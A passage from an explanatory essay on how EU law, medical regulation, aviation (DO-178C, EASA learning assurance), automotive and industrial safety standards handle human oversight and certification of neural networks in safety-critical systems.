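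**Article 14** requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its capabilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, although experiments suggest that awareness alone won't make them good at catching errors. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. This rule requires people to verify individual outputs, while the rest of the article only requires that they be able to intervene.

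**Article 86** gives rights to people affected by a decision. For example, if a bank refuses someone a loan on the basis of a high-risk system's output, the applicant can ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the article includes no test of whether the explanation matches how the system actually produced its output, so an applicant would be unlikely to discover that the bank had passed on a wrong explanation in good faith. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the other two articles, and it is less clear how the delay affects it.

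Europe would regulate the heart-drug rule differently. Software that informs treatment decisions generally counts as a medical device there, even if a doctor can read and review its reasoning, and an independent body would normally have to assess a program that sets doses. The maker would have to provide clinical evidence for the readable rule as well as for the network. Articles 13 and 14 would also apply from August 2028, although SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the amendment includes relief for particular sectors, so the details could differ. Article 86 would probably not help the patient, because it applies to the Act's list of stand-alone uses, not to medical devices in general.

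Neither American nor European medical law therefore guarantees that anyone has understood a dosing rule. The American exemption comes closest, but it depends on the individual doctor making the effort to understand the rule. European law has stricter evidence requirements for readable software, but relies mostly on instructions and training to help doctors understand it.

### Why weights break the trace

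Medical AI usually advises a person who remains responsible for the patient. But the National Academies committee points out that other safety-critical fields generally require developers to show before deployment that a system is safe without relying on someone to step in.

Aviation has the most demanding version of this approach. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers of the most critical programs break each requirement into smaller ones and link these to the code and to tests. If a requirement is to sound a warning when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up, a reviewer can find the lines of code that do this and the tests that exercise them. She can also trace any line back to the requirement it serves, and a line that serves none shouldn't be there.

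A neural network for recognising runways might have a million weights. No requirement explains why one of them is 0.037 rather than 0.038, and changing it could slightly affect the response to every image. The requirement "recognise the runway" also can't be divided into requirements for individual weights.

Developers can't learn what a neural network's weights do by measuring how much of its code has run during testing. The code that operates a network is mostly a short loop that multiplies and adds numbers, so a few images could run every line and produce a perfect coverage score.

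### Early safety criteria for neural networks

In the early 2000s, Kurd and Kelly observed in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* that safety-critical industries were using neural networks only in advisory roles because nobody had produced a convincing safety case for a larger role. A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British defence standards required a safety case to include evidence from analysis of the software as well as from testing, but most work on neural networks offered only test results.

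Kurd and Kelly proposed four criteria:

- The network performs the intended function, or a part of it that is safe to use alone.
- Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, so that further learning doesn't spoil answers it already gets right.
- It tolerates faulty inputs. They considered this optional for some uses.
- It never produces a hazardous output, whatever the input.

Part of the last criterion can be fairly easy to meet. A few readable lines of code could stop the heart-drug network from exceeding the maximum safe dose, but they would not catch a lower dose that is wrong for a particular patient.

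The first criterion is much harder. Kurd and Kelly thought that studying only a network's inputs and outputs, as TREPAN does, would not be enough, because the network would remain a black box. They wanted engineers to analyse its internal parts, and suggested building networks from modules with recognisable functions. They also suggested letting a network learn during development but not in use, though they warned that such restrictions could reduce its performance. They did not work out a full safety case for any network, so their criteria are more a goal than a method for reaching it.

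### Tracing requirements to data

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has since proposed an alternative called learning assurance, which it described in a concept paper in 2024. It proposed formal specifications in November 2025. For a runway detector, developers would first define the conditions in which it has to work, such as weather, light and type of runway. They would then set requirements for the training data, record how they trained the network, test it on separate data, and check that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the one they tested.

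The trace now leads from a requirement to data and test results instead of a line of code. This can expose some gaps before the system is used in flight. Four types of weather, three levels of light and five runway surfaces make 60 combinations, and a reviewer can see if snow-covered runways at dusk are missing from the data. But ten conditions with four values each would make more than a million combinations, too many to cover fully. Even complete data don't prove that the network learned the right thing. It may rely on an irrelevant feature, as the program that used snow to identify animals did.

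EASA also wants explanations for the engineers who develop a system and the pilots who use it. If nobody can explain the network well enough, the developers have to reduce the risk by other means, such as a conventional program that monitors it. The 2024 paper covers only systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later.

Road-vehicle standards have moved in a similar direction. ISO 26262 deals mainly with hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers cases where nothing is broken but the system isn't good enough, such as a working camera whose software fails to recognise a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, gives guidance on AI, covering safety requirements, training data, a documented safety argument and monitoring after release. Developers who follow it need to justify their confidence in a network,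 but they don't have to be able to interpret what the network has learned.

The National Academies committee notes that American aviation regulators usually take part early in development, while the federal road-safety agency more often gets involved near the end. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so a company can sell a car without an official reviewing its safety argument. The committee wants manufacturers to demonstrate safety before broad use. It also suggests creating review boards, like those that approve medical research on people, to examine plans for using machine learning in safety-critical systems.

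In industrial control, the 2010 edition of the general safety standard, IEC 61508, advised against using AI to correct faults at the three highest of its four safety levels. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, is more flexible and sorts AI components into three classes. Engineers can assess the first class under existing safety standards. The second requires additional methods, and no known methods are sufficient for the third. A chemical plant could still use a component from the third class to improve its output, as long as a separate shutdown system with traceable code protects the workers.
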